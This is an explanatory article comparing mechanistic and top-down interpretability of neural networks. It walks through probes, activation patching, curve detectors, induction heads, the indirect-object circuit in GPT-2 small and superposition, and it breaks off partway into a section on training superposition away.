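# Mechanistic and top-down interpretability: two ways of understanding neural networks

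## What the two approaches look at inside a network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets its constants, called weights. Developers design the training, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and they almost never know what those rules are.

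Mechanistic interpretability starts with a network's small parts, works out what each one does and how they connect, and uses this to explain the larger network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Top-down interpretability starts with a concept people already have, such as honesty, and looks for the pattern of activity that represents it, leaving aside the parts that produce the pattern. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made the case for this approach in *Representation Engineering*, which gave the approach's best-known programme its name.

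Both kinds of researcher study the same object, and mostly with the same tools.

### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given "The cat meows for", a model might predict "dinner". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, in this case four. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model that can grow to tens of thousands in a large one. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

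Each of the four vectors then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. Later layers can use whatever an earlier layer added, unless a layer in between has subtracted it.

Two kinds of layer take turns. Attention layers move information between tokens. Without them the model would have to guess what follows "for" from the word "for" alone, since nothing about the cat would ever reach the last position. Every attention layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side and each add their own output to the stream. What a head adds at token i is the sum, over that token and all earlier tokens j, of

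A(i,j) · W · x(j)

where x(j) is the vector at token j, A(i,j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when it works on token i, and W is a matrix that training has settled once and for all. A fixes where the head looks and W fixes what it copies from there, and researchers can study the two separately. In the example, one head might bring something about "cat" to the position of "for" while another brings something about "meows".

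The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, contains the neurons and processes each token's vector separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes it through a simple non-linear function (such as one that turns negative values into zero) and adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "for" into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If "dinner" gets the highest score, it is the model's best guess.

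A network's activations are all the numbers it computes as it processes an input, so they change with each input while the weights stay the same. Mechanistic researchers use both. Elhage and colleagues, for example, worked out much of what their very small transformers did directly from the weights. Top-down researchers work almost entirely with activations.

### What it means for a concept to be a direction

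*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers who studied single neurons found that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of input with no obvious connection.

The residual stream is even harder to interpret. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have fed into the stream as it has dimensions. The stream also has no natural axes. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean something on its own.

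So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations, so it gives a weight to each neuron or coordinate. To measure how strongly an activation points in that direction, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products. Suppose a toy network's activation is (2, 0, 1) and the direction for "animal" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The reading is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. An activation with a higher reading has more "animal" in it, whatever its individual numbers are.

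Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature, the basic unit of what a network represents, as a direction of this kind. Directions may overlap, which lets a network store more features than it has neurons (superposition). The idea that concepts are directions is an assumption, which Davies and Khakzar (2024) call the linear subspace hypothesis in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They give a good reason for caution: a classifier has to make its classes separable by a flat boundary only in its final layer, so earlier layers may encode some properties nonlinearly.

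### The shared tools

Some methods only observe the network, which yields correlations. Others intervene in it, because researchers have to change something and measure the effect to learn what causes what.

A probe is an observational tool, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Davies and Khakzar's example is a probe that receives the activations for "The cat meows for dinner" and labels the words determiner, noun, verb, preposition and noun. If the probe succeeds, this information can be extracted from the activations, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

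Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting one, while the network runs. In the toy network, adding three units of "animal" turns (2, 0, 1) into (3.8, 0, 3.4) and raises the reading from 2 to 5. If the output then becomes more about animals, that is causal evidence that the direction can influence behaviour, though the network may not normally produce the behaviour this way.

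Ablation removes or neutralises a component or a direction to see what the network can no longer do. Taking "animal" out of the toy activation leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6), so the reading is zero. Ablation gives causal evidence, but the evidence depends on what replaces the removed part. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes projects that use zeros and others that use the component's average over a dataset, and reports the objection that both can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

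Activation patching answers that objection by replacing an activation with its value from another real input. Suppose a model continues "The cat" with "meows" and "The dog" with "barks". A researcher runs the dog text, overwrites one activation with its value from the cat text, and checks whether the model now predicts "meows". This is also causal evidence, and what it shows depends on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising, which copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from noising, which copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original was necessary. The two can give different results. In an example from the same guide, noising picks out three components (the embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace", one attention head and one neuron in the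 next layer), while denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean value already contains whatever the other two contributed.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can establish that a component matters to some behaviour while leaving several accounts of what the component does possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls for several kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit (a set of connected components that carries out a task). Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and the effect should hold on examples that were not used to find the circuit.

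### Marr's levels

The idea that one system can have several correct explanations at different levels came to interpretability from the study of vision. In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register to argue that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels.

The top level describes what the device computes and why. The register adds because shoppers expect certain things of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together with one or two others, these expectations define addition mathematically. The middle level describes how the register adds, which includes how it represents prices, for instance in Arabic numerals, and its algorithm, for instance adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child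 who adds two numbers column by column may be following the same algorithm as the register, without wires or transistors.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so some phenomena need an explanation at one level and not at another. For example, the afterimage you see after glancing at a light bulb comes from the physical mechanisms of the eye and brain. The Necker cube is a line drawing that flips between two three-dimensional interpretations, and few people would be satisfied by an account of the neurons that never mentioned those interpretations.

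A trained network fits this scheme only with some effort. Davies and Khakzar point out that, without any interpretation, one can say that the network's representations are its vectors and its algorithm is the arithmetic that runs from input to output. This is correct but explains nothing. Researchers want a middle level of description, in terms people can follow, that covers both what the network represents and what operations it performs on those representations. Much of the dispute between the two approaches is about which of these to study first.

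### Two views of the brain

Neuroscientists have had the same dispute. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer named two positions that their colleagues had mostly held without spelling them out. On the Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington for his work on reflexes, cognition comes from signals passing between particular neurons along particular connections. On the Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield for his work on distributed networks, cognition is movement through a representational space made up of the activity of a whole population of neurons.

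Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and has to indicate with its eyes which way most of them are going. A Sherringtonian traces the pathway from neurons in one visual area, which respond to motion in a given direction, to neurons in another area, which add up the evidence until it crosses a threshold and the eyes move. A Hopfieldian starts with the population of neurons. Many neurons in the second area show no build-up of evidence individually, but the build-up appears when researchers combine their activity. The Hopfieldian then explains the decision by the path of this combined activity through a space whose axes are, say, the strength of the motion and the choice.

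Each side accepts what the other measures, but they disagree about which level of explanation comes first. A Sherringtonian can accept population codes as long as the explanation rests on single neurons and their wiring, and a Hopfieldian can treat the wiring as a lower-level explanation of the representational space.

Zou and colleagues carried the distinction over to AI, matching mechanistic interpretability with Sherrington and representation engineering with Hopfield, and set it against the lower two of Marr's levels:

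| Marr's level | Mechanistic interpretability (Sherringtonian) | Representation engineering (Hopfieldian) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Connections from node to node | Representational spaces |
| Implementation | Neurons, pathways, circuits | Activity of whole populations of neurons |

Both approaches have entries in both rows of the table, so "top-down" does not mean "at the higher of Marr's levels". A mechanistic researcher who describes a circuit as an algorithm works at the same level as a top-down researcher who maps a representational space.

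The match with Sherrington is also looser than it appears in the table. Mechanistic researchers now build many of their circuits out of learned features, and a feature that is a direction across many neurons resembles the Hopfieldian view. They have kept Sherrington's insistence on connections. Neuroscientists had not settled how the two views relate either. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a 2023 CCN conference workshop where both Barack and Krakauer spoke, left open whether the two views could merge, one should absorb the other, or they should stay separate and complementary.

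### The labels are not fixed

Some research papers use "top-down" and "bottom-up" differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) apply both terms to work within mechanistic interpretability. In their usage, top-down researchers first propose an algorithm that might solve the task and then try to align it with the network, while bottom-up researchers first isolate a circuit and then work out what it does. Neither term refers to studying high-level concepts such as honesty. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe all mechanistic methods as united by a "top-down approach", although a few pages earlier they describe the field as starting from low-level components and building upward.

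The meaning of "mechanistic" also varies. Sharkey and colleagues count two kinds of work as mechanistic: reverse engineering, which means finding components and then investigating what they do, and concept-based interpretability, which means picking a concept and looking for components that match it. They even cite Zou and colleagues' paper among recent examples of mechanistic research. Under this usage, there is one field with two methods, and top-down interpretability is no longer a rival approach.

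Researchers also classify individual tools differently. Probing is much older than mechanistic interpretability, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that many people now count it as part of that field. Zou and colleagues list linear probes among the forerunners of their own top-down programme. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues treat them as a step in reverse engineering, while Davies and Khakzar group them with probing under the study of representations and put circuits in a separate category.

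From here on, mechanistic or bottom-up interpretability means explaining a network by reverse-engineering its small parts and how they connect. Top-down interpretability means explaining it by locating and manipulating representations of high-level concepts, setting aside the lower-level mechanisms. The label depends on the aim of the work, not the tool. A probe for honesty is top-down when a company uses it to monitor a chatbot, but mechanistic when a researcher uses it to find out what one attention head passes to another. Similarly, work with a sparse autoencoder is mechanistic if the features become parts of a circuit, and top-down if someone only picks out a feature and increases its activation. Circuit research that begins with a guess at the algorithm counts as mechanistic here, although Sun and Toneva would call it top-down.

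## The case for reverse-engineering from small parts

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for explaining a neural network by starting with individual neurons and the weights between them, rather than with the behaviour of the whole network, even if tracing them took thousands of hours. They compared this to the microscope, which let biologists see cells and led to a new science of studying them. Olah and colleagues had expected a mess at this scale, but found that they could often read the connections between neurons as an algorithm.

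### Three claims about neural networks

Most of their examples come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs from a large collection called ImageNet into categories. They made three claims about networks in general:

1. The basic unit of a network is the feature, which corresponds to a direction and is often just a single neuron. Early layers have features for edges and curves, and later layers have features for things like floppy ears and wheels. Researchers can study them rigorously.
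2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these rigorously too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

They described the claims as speculative and modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

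Universality had the weakest support. Olah and colleagues had seen a couple of simple features recur in several vision networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They didn't think circuit research would fail without universality, but they expected it to look very different. If the claim holds, researchers can build something like a periodic table of features and use it on every new model. If it is mostly false, they will have to focus on a few important models and hope these stop changing every year.

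The first claim was also controversial. Other researchers had argued that vision networks mostly respond to texture, or that neurons that seemed meaningful had been misunderstood. Olah and colleagues agreed that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which makes a circuit very hard to read. Olah's team traced the problem to superposition and hoped that someone would find a way to separate the meanings.

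Researchers didn't anticipate some of the features they found. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps locate the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. A researcher who only searched for a list of known concepts would probably have missed them.

### Seven arguments for one feature

Curve detectors are neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues chose them as a test case because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or faces, which many people doubted. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

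Four of the arguments are about how the neurons respond to images. First, when an optimisation program builds an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, the image shows curves. This is causal evidence, since the program only adds what makes the neuron fire more. Second, the ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Third, the neuron responds to artificial drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Fourth, slowly rotating a photograph that excites one neuron makes that neuron stop firing and the next member of the family start.

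In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and his co-authors ran these tests in more detail on a single neuron, which fires in 11% of cases. Many of the photographs that made it fire most strongly were of clocks, so someone who looked only at the photographs could have concluded that it detects clocks. The researchers therefore traced which neurons in the previous layer had made it fire, and found that these were responding to the curves in the image. Cammarata also labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity, weighted by how strongly it fired.

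That leaves a lot of activity unexplained. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images that make the neuron misfire, and many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves did contain faint ones. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also change the neuron's response by several standard deviations.

The other three arguments use the connections between neurons. Olah and colleagues could read a method for detecting curves directly from the weights. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, and the weights between two such neurons form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. When both neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later neuron is therefore excited when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve running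 the right way at points along this curve. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the later neuron.

The researchers also found that the later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as expected. Finally, they set all the weights of a small network by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of sizes and orientations.

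The handmade network is especially good evidence because building it required knowing how to compute the neuron's response, not just which images excite it. Even so, Olah and colleagues didn't understand the role of many small weights, and they didn't rule out that some other kind of image occasionally makes a curve detector fire. They concluded only that any such images must be rare or have a weaker effect.

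### Circuits as an epistemic foundation

Even researchers who ultimately want to know whether a model is honest have reason to start with small parts, such as curve detectors. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) argues that it is very easy to fool oneself when studying neural networks. A network does so much computation that some of it will correlate with almost any plausible hypothesis. Researchers who search top-down for evidence of their hypothesis will therefore often find it, even if the hypothesis is false.

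His example is a network that detects dog heads. Suppose one layer has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and only the next layer combines them into a dog-head detector. A researcher who expects to find a dog-head detector trains a linear probe on the earlier layer. The probe can add up the three signals. If each signal is 1 when the part is present, a dog's head scores 3 and a furry animal with eyes but no snout scores 2, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. The probe is accurate, so the researcher reports a dog-head detector, but the layer contains only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes.

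The mistake matters when the parts appear without the whole, because a jumble of snout, fur and eyes would also score 3 on this probe. According to Olah and colleagues, InceptionV1 uses a more sophisticated method. Over three layers, it has one pathway for dog heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. Later neurons respond to either. Where the network detects a head together with a neck, it also checks that the head is on the correct side. A researcher could not learn any of this from the probe's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

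An intervention might not reveal the mistake either. If the researcher removed the probe's direction from the earlier layer, the signals for snouts, fur and eyes would get weaker. The real dog-head detector would receive less input, so the network would get worse at recognising dogs, as the false hypothesis also predicts. To find the error, the researcher would have to look at how the next layer uses the three signals.

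Olah instead proposes treating circuits as an epistemic foundation, a level at which researchers can check whether a claim is true. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they change its weights, and if the prediction fails, they have misunderstood the circuit. Researchers can even work out the behaviour of a very small circuit mathematically. Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that claims about circuits cover much less than claims about a whole model, but they hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break the large claims down into small ones.

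Olah compares this foundation to the axioms of mathematics and the machine instructions of a computer program. Mathematicians rarely write proofs from axioms and programmers rarely think in machine instructions, but both can return to them when they need to check something. Similarly, he expects much of the exciting work in mechanistic interpretability to be about larger structures built on circuits. He compares circuits to tiny veins and asks whether networks also have something like a heart or a respiratory system.

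Researchers found some evidence of larger structure in vision models. Features often form families, as the curve detectors do, and the weights between two families follow a regular pattern, so a researcher can understand many features at once. In networks with parallel branches, related neurons tend to gather in the same branch, though this breaks down in later layers. Olah also hopes that a theory of the small parts can predict where a theory of the whole will fail. In physics, for example, the ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting that exception requires a finer-grained theory.

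One can accept Olah's warning about probes without accepting that everyone should start with circuits. He appeals to "hard won experience" but doesn't count how often top-down searches have gone wrong. Bottom-up researchers can fool themselves too, as the clock photographs show. Their programme also depends on people being able to understand the algorithms inside networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argues that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. The best support for the conjecture comes from cases where researchers have found such an algorithm.

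### How an induction head works

One of the clearest cases in a language model is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "desk" followed "plum" earlier, the head makes the model more likely to predict "desk" the next time "plum" appears.

An attention head calculates its attention shares from vectors called queries and keys. For the token it is working on, the head computes a query, which roughly describes what to look for. For that token and every earlier one, it computes a key, which describes what is there. The head multiplies the query with each key entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.

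Suppose the text is "plum desk rain plum" and each word is one token. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and writes what it finds there into the residual stream. In the second layer, the induction head works on the final "plum". Its query amounts to "which token came after plum?", and its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote:

| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Score for "after plum" | Share of attention |
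|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | (nothing before it) | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | desk | after plum | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | rain | after desk | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | plum | after rain | 0 | 1% |

The scores are made up, and the rounded shares come from the standard formula, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Nearly all the attention goes to position 2. The head copies the identity of the token there, "desk", to the final position and raises the score of "desk" as the next token. If the model then outputs "desk", the same two heads raise the score of "rain", and so on through the sequence.

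The previous-token head lets the induction head's keys describe the token one place back. Without it, a query for "plum" could only match "plum" itself, and the induction head would copy the wrong word. An induction head of this kind needs two layers because the first has to write the information before the second can search for it. If there is no earlier match, the induction heads in this model attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

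Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The sequence had no grammar or familiar phrases that the model could use, but the heads still attended to the expected places. The researchers then checked the weights. If the explanation is right, one matrix in an induction head should match each token with itself, and another should copy each token to itself. Such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues, which can be calculated without running the model. Both matrices scored extremely high on this measure in all the induction heads. The researchers weren't sure it was the best measure of copying, but the way they had first picked out the heads didn't guarantee this result.

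In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested whether induction heads also matter in models larger than the tiny two-layer ones. They studied 34 transformers and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This ability appeared abruptly early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed at the same time. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, in-context learning appeared at that point too.

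Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models without MLPs, but described their evidence in large models as medium and correlational, because they could no longer work out the exact circuitry from the weights. They also defined induction heads in large models by what the heads do with repeated random tokens, so a head could meet the definition even if no one had shown that it uses the two-step mechanism above.

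Researchers have since found related circuits. *Selective Induction Heads* studies attention-only transformers that learn from sequences in which the distance between related tokens changes with the context. These models learn to identify the right distance and copy the token that far back. The paper also gives a detailed construction of a three-layer transformer that does this, much as Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt the curve detectors.

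### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a larger behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that nobody had simplified for the study. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to do this is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that remains.

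The researchers generated 100,000 sentences like this one from 15 templates. They measured the logit difference, the score the model gives the correct name minus the score it gives the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because its authors can compare their findings with the known circuit. It reports an accuracy of 79.7% with its own prompts and scoring.

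To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards. With ordinary activation patching, a change can spread through everything that follows, but they wanted to know which heads influence which others directly. So they developed path patching, which works like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and save all the activations.
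2. Run the original sentence again, replacing one head's output with its output from the other version. Keep every other head fixed at its original output, so that the change cannot travel through them. Record what now arrives at the target, which can be the final output or the input to a later head.
3. Run the original sentence once more with only this new value at the target, let everything after it respond normally, and see how much the logit difference drops.

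Three heads near the end of the model have a large positive effect on the output. They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. To test the copying, the researchers calculated what these heads would output if they attended perfectly to a name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

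Next, they used path patching to find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Four earlier heads were responsible, which they called S-inhibition heads, after S for the subject, John. Another round of patching led to the heads that notice the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Kind of head | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Write "John" into the residual stream of the token after the first "John" |
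| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first and signal the same thing |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
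| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are gone |

Some of these findings were unexpected. Induction heads normally copy the next token in a pattern, but here later heads use their output to locate the first "John". The negative name movers work against the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The researchers found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

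The researchers also worked out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the name to avoid (John) or the position to avoid (wherever the first "John" stands). They took the output of these heads from altered sentences in which one or both signals pointed the wrong way and patched it into the original. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it refers to an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now strongly preferred "John".

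### Testing the circuit

The 26 heads seem to make sense together, but they might not be the whole explanation, so Wang and colleagues set three tests. Each involves removing heads, which here means replacing a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that there is a name in a certain place, but removes which name it is and whether it is repeated.

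A circuit is faithful if it performs as well as the full model, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. Here F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's with all other heads removed. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and still leave out half the explanation. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for the same task and either is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will still get a perfect score. A circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after we remove the same heads K from both, so that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every possible K. In the example, removing the circuit the researcher found leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model can still do the task with the other circuit.

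There are too many possible sets K to try them all. The gaps were small when Wang and colleagues picked sets at random or removed one whole kind of head at a time. But when they used a search that built up the worst set one step at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit failed this version of the test on sets that mixed different kinds of heads in ways the researchers could not interpret.

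A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. Because of the backups, removing a head may have no effect unless some other heads are removed too. So for each part, the researchers looked for a set of other parts whose removal would make its contribution visible. Removing each part then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This rules out completely irrelevant parts, but 1% is a low threshold.

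They also compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup and negative name movers, among others. The smaller circuit was about as faithful as the full one, but random removals quickly showed that it was less complete. Under the hardest search, both did about equally badly. Researchers have since raised further doubts about what tests like these can show.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the insertion. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, which suggests that the errors came from repeating the correct name rather than from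 adding a sentence. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

### What a circuit shows that a probe does not

Suppose a researcher trained a probe on GPT-2 small's activations at the second "John" to predict whether the name had appeared before. The probe would probably succeed, since the duplicate token heads write that information there. But the researcher still wouldn't know which heads had written it, whether later heads read it, or whether those later heads use the name itself or its position.

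Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property, the model must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the model get the property wrong. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. The experiments on the S-inhibition heads address all three, because reversing the heads' signals made the model treat Mary as the name to avoid and answer "John".

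Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model. The 87% figure measures only behavioural faithfulness. Path patching tests individual connections between the steps, so it provides some evidence of explanatory faithfulness that a probe cannot provide.

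The evidence for the second kind still has large gaps. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the MLPs out of their explanation, although the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they again found a few heads that directly affect the output, but some of these did not attend to either name.

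## How mechanistic research moved from neurons to learned features

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small leaves out the MLP layers, where the neurons are. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) called a transformer with a single MLP layer "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". To trace a computation through an MLP, researchers have to know what each of its parts represents, and single neurons turned out to be the wrong parts to interpret.

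### Why single neurons failed as units

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cats' legs. Images optimised to excite it show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common property. Olah and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation that the neuron detects something subtle that all three share.

The same network also has a neuron that detects only cars, by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as evidence that polysemantic neurons are not just the result of failing to separate concepts, since the network had already separated out cars before mixing them with dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer can still distinguish them, and the network needs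 one fewer neuron.

Individual neurons are harder to interpret in language models. One neuron that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and colleagues had already found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

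Studying larger components instead of neurons doesn't solve the problem. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads can be polysemantic too, and that some representations may span several layers.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would really store more features than it has dimensions, so they built a toy model in which they knew the features in advance. It squeezes a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

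h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU turns negative values into zero.

Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With the biases at zero, the model does this:

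| Active features | Stored as | Readings before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One feature on its own comes back exactly, because ReLU removes the false readings of −0.5. Two features together come back at half strength, and three cancel out. The first stored number also responds to all three features, so anyone who recorded only that number would call it polysemantic.

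Whether the triangle is better than ignoring one feature depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active 5% of the time, independently of the others. A model that gives two features a dimension each and ignores the third makes a squared error of 1 whenever the third is active, or 0.05 on average. The triangle makes errors only when at least two features are active at once, which happens 0.7% of the time, and its average error is about 0.004. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle's average error rises to 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 from ignoring a feature.

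ReLU is essential here because it removes the readings of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions. Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, in which each feature causes false readings of about +0.31 for its neighbours. ReLU alone does not remove these positive readings. The trained model learns slightly negative biases that remove them, and slightly longer directions to compensate for the biases.

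When Elhage and colleagues varied a feature's rarity and importance, the model switched abruptly between leaving it out, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with equally important features and describes a partial stage in between, where stored features already overlap but the model still leaves some out.

Real models have far more than two dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Even so, Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of their toy model carries over to real networks. Features were independent in most of their experiments, but the features of real text are often closely related. Bricken and colleagues think real models pack related features together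 more tightly than the toy model does.

### Why researchers did not simply train it away

One response is to train networks without superposition. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time trying to do this by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case to one. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

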